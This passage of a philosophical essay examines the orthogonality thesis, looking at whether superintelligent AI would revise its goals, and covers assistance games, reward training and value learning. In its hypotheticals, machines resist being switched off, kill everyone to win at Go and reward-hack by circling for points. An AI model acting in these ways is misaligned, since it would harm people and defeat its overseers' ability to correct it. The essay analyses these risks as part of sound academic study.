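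Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the ability to question goals does come with intelligence, at least the kind people worry about. The fear that a superintelligent machine might escape human control relies on a notion of general intelligence as human intelligence, but more of it. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given. Müller and Cannon conclude that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses.

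Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't suppose it could realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can think about its power supply couldn't also think about whether to play.

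Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts, but that intelligence includes rejecting the false ones, just as greater intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He says that for an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leading to more wins", so the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false.

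This assumes that the machine could mean nothing else by "better". Häggström anticipates this objection and considers readings that don't depend on the machine's goal, such as that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could surely know that this is true, but knowing it might or might not change what the machine did. Häggström allows that the possibility of objective moral truth leaves some of these issues unsettled.

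He also explains why a machine that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. If its goal is making paperclips, it would judge whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal by which choice would lead to more paperclips. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that a machine might be fully able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Both replies assume that an agent judges possible goals only by the goal it already has. The orthogonality thesis needs this to be true only of some possible machines, and it is. But the assumption poorly describes the lawyer who gave up wanting to be a partner, and it can't show that intelligent agents *in general* would keep their goals.

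Dung also responds to a 2020 paper in which Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to morally relevant features may develop together, so that a machine could not easily lose one without damaging the other. Dung answers that a machine could be the best in the world at moral reasoning, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about morality. This is a good answer if Railton means only an ability to reach correct moral conclusions. If he also means being moved by what one notices, then whether this sensitivity tends to accompany general intelligence is an empirical question, and the distinction between reasoning and caring doesn't settle it. Still, even on Railton's view, a generally intelligent machine could lack this sensitivity.

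### Beliefs that have to motivate

The objection from motivating beliefs is strongest when it relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. If there are objective moral truths, if a superintelligent machine would know them, and if internalism is true, then the machine would have some motivation to act morally. Dung attributes a version of this argument to an earlier work by Häggström.

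These premises have considerable support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But Dung adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists. Many internalists also claim only that a moral judgement motivates someone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

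Even the strongest internalism doesn't help, Dung argues, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists know that a professor of ethics could give good moral advice and be completely unmoved by it, but they say that such a person isn't *really* making moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion that Dung says is not comforting.

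His reply amounts to an argument for Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could be intelligent without the motivating beliefs. The argument works if the machine lacks only the motivation. If the machine also lacked some understanding it needed to predict people or make plans, its amorality would make it less capable, and the orthogonality thesis would be less secure.

Two papers show how much depends on such conditions. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values, whether or not its designers want this. But a machine that knew every moral truth and ignored them all would presumably not count as a genuine moral agent, and nothing guarantees that an intelligent machine will be one. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether moral judgements motivate by themselves. It argues that an AI could commit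 itself to a course of action on the basis of its moral judgements even if they don't.

### A fixed goal and a goal to be discovered

The machines in the examples so far have had one simple goal. Some researchers propose instead to build machines that are uncertain about what they should pursue and learn it from people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of this idea, and its mathematical models are called assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine act together, and the machine's task is to get what the person wants. Only the person knows at the start what that is, so the machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence of it.

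Suppose a machine shops for a man and doesn't know whether he prefers butter or margarine. It gets a utility of 1 for bringing home what he wants and 0 otherwise. Its credence that he wants butter is 0.4, so it plans to buy margarine. Then it sees him take butter from a friend's table. It gives this a probability of 0.9 if he prefers butter and 0.2 if he prefers margarine. Its new credence that he wants butter is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

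| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that he wants butter | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Expected utility of buying butter | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Expected utility of buying margarine | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Utility of buying what he wants | 1 | 1 |

The machine now plans to buy butter, so evidence has changed what it pursues. But only the first three rows have changed. If θ stands for a hypothesis about what the man wants, the machine assigns to each action *a* the value:

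V(a) = the sum, over every θ, of P(θ | his behaviour) × U(a, θ)

Here U(a, θ) is how well action a turns out if θ is true. The evidence changes P but not U. A machine with a fixed goal of making paperclips uses a formula of the same form, with hypotheses about wire and factories instead of the man. In both machines, evidence corrects an estimate but not the final goal. The shopping machine's estimate is like the detective's list, because it has to match what the man is like, while its goal of getting him what he wants still works like the shopper's list.

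The difference between the two machines matters a great deal in practice, because the second has a reason to accept correction. If the man complains that it bought the wrong thing, his complaint is evidence about θ. But if its final goal is simply to get him what he wants, and it learns that he wants poison for a neighbour, it has only learned what to buy. This discovery would count against the purchase only if the designers had given the machine a different final goal, such as getting him what he would want if he were a better person.

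Arbital's article explains why a machine would let evidence change its estimates but not its goal. A machine that wants to make paperclips has good reason to let its beliefs depend on its sensors, because accurate beliefs help it make more. It has no such reason to let its preference for paperclips depend on them, since it wouldn't expect this to lead to more paperclips. This explanation doesn't rely on the metaphor of fit, but it does assume that the machine already has a goal by which to judge what should depend on its sensors.

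The mathematics doesn't require U to stay fixed. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher Olav Vassend's observation that the formal theory would equally allow an agent to hold its probabilities constant and update its utilities. Designers could therefore build a machine that changed U when it found a worthier goal. Häggström discusses such a machine in reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was more important. Häggström answers that if it switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard and then to pursue that, rather than simply to maximise paperclips.

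That is the right description of a machine with the deeper standard written into its program. As a general rule it is too easy, because if we redescribe an agent's goal whenever the goal seems to change, we make it true by definition that final goals never respond to evidence. The Humean's claim that a man who loses interest in his brother's respect had only ever wanted a more satisfying kind of respect has the same problem. With an explicit utility function, we can at least check the program, but many AI systems have no line of code that specifies their goal.

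A machine may also have a reason to change its goal that isn't evidence against the goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. There will be more paperclips if the maximiser gives up its goal, so it rewrites the goal. The captor's offer is not evidence that paperclips are bad, just as a demon's reward for wanting something terrible is not evidence that the thing is good.

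### Changing a goal by training

Designers usually shape a machine's goals by training it, and this too can change a goal without giving the machine a reason to change it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make it more likely to repeat what scored well. Dung argues that the reward function, which designers specify from outside, determines such a system's final goal. He relies on a thin notion of a goal, on which saying that a system has a goal means describing a pattern in its behaviour.

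One of his examples is a system that plays a video game and learns to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles. Like the hypnotist who plants a desire, the training gave the system a strong tendency to do this but no evidence that it was worth doing. If the designers notice the problem and retrain the system to finish the game, they have a good reason for the change, but the system need not have one.

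The Humean thesis allows that all sorts of causes can change a desire, so the fact that training changes goals is no objection to it. Railton might reply that training resembles the way he thinks people learn what to want, since rewards strengthen some tendencies and disappointments weaken others. But he counts such a change as learning only if the new valuations correspond to genuine values. Training could meet that condition if the designers chose a reward that tracked something worthwhile, but this would be due to their choice rather than the system's intelligence.

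### Whether some abilities require certain goals

Dung thinks the way to undermine the orthogonality thesis is to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Training offers some evidence that abilities don't depend on goals in this way, since the same methods can produce great skill at maximising very different rewards, including silly ones. He leaves open whether this would still hold for the wide range of abilities that a superintelligent machine would need.

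In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that it would not. Any agent in the real world faces far too many possible actions to evaluate them all, so it needs a way to ignore almost all of them. Evolution gave living things many preferences that do this, such as a dislike of bitter berries. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn something similar from human writing, because they continue a text in ways that are plausible given what people have written, which reflects people's values as well as their knowledge. If you ask such a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, Heylighen thinks it will never suggest using human flesh. A machine that judged every step only by how many paperclips resulted would have too many possibilities to calculate.

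Heylighen is at least addressing the right question, because he claims that values are part of what makes intelligence work. But his argument shows that an agent needs a way to tell what is relevant, which need not be a set of final goals. Arbital's article points out that a paperclip maximiser can do science well without valuing it for its own sake, as long as it understands what the results will be useful for. It could likewise learn rules of thumb about what to ignore and follow them to make more paperclips.

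His claim about language models is also a claim about what training on human writing tends to produce. A model that learned from other texts would absorb other values, and developers usually train these models further with rewards. Even if every model so far had picked up decent values along with its knowledge, those values would have come from the people who wrote the texts, not from the models' intelligence.

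Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, challenges the thesis on different grounds. He starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that could pursue any reward but would need unlimited computing power. AIXI's performance depends on the machine that interprets its instructions, and Bennett regards this machine as a kind of body. He argues that every body favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

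This is a good reason not to think of intelligence as something we could move from one machine to another and apply to any goal. It would refute the claim that a particular machine could pursue every goal equally well. But Bennett also holds that every body can be optimal for *some* goal, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can let the body vary with the goal. To refute the thesis, Bennett would have to find a goal that no possible body could pursue intelligently, and making paperclips is unlikely to be one.
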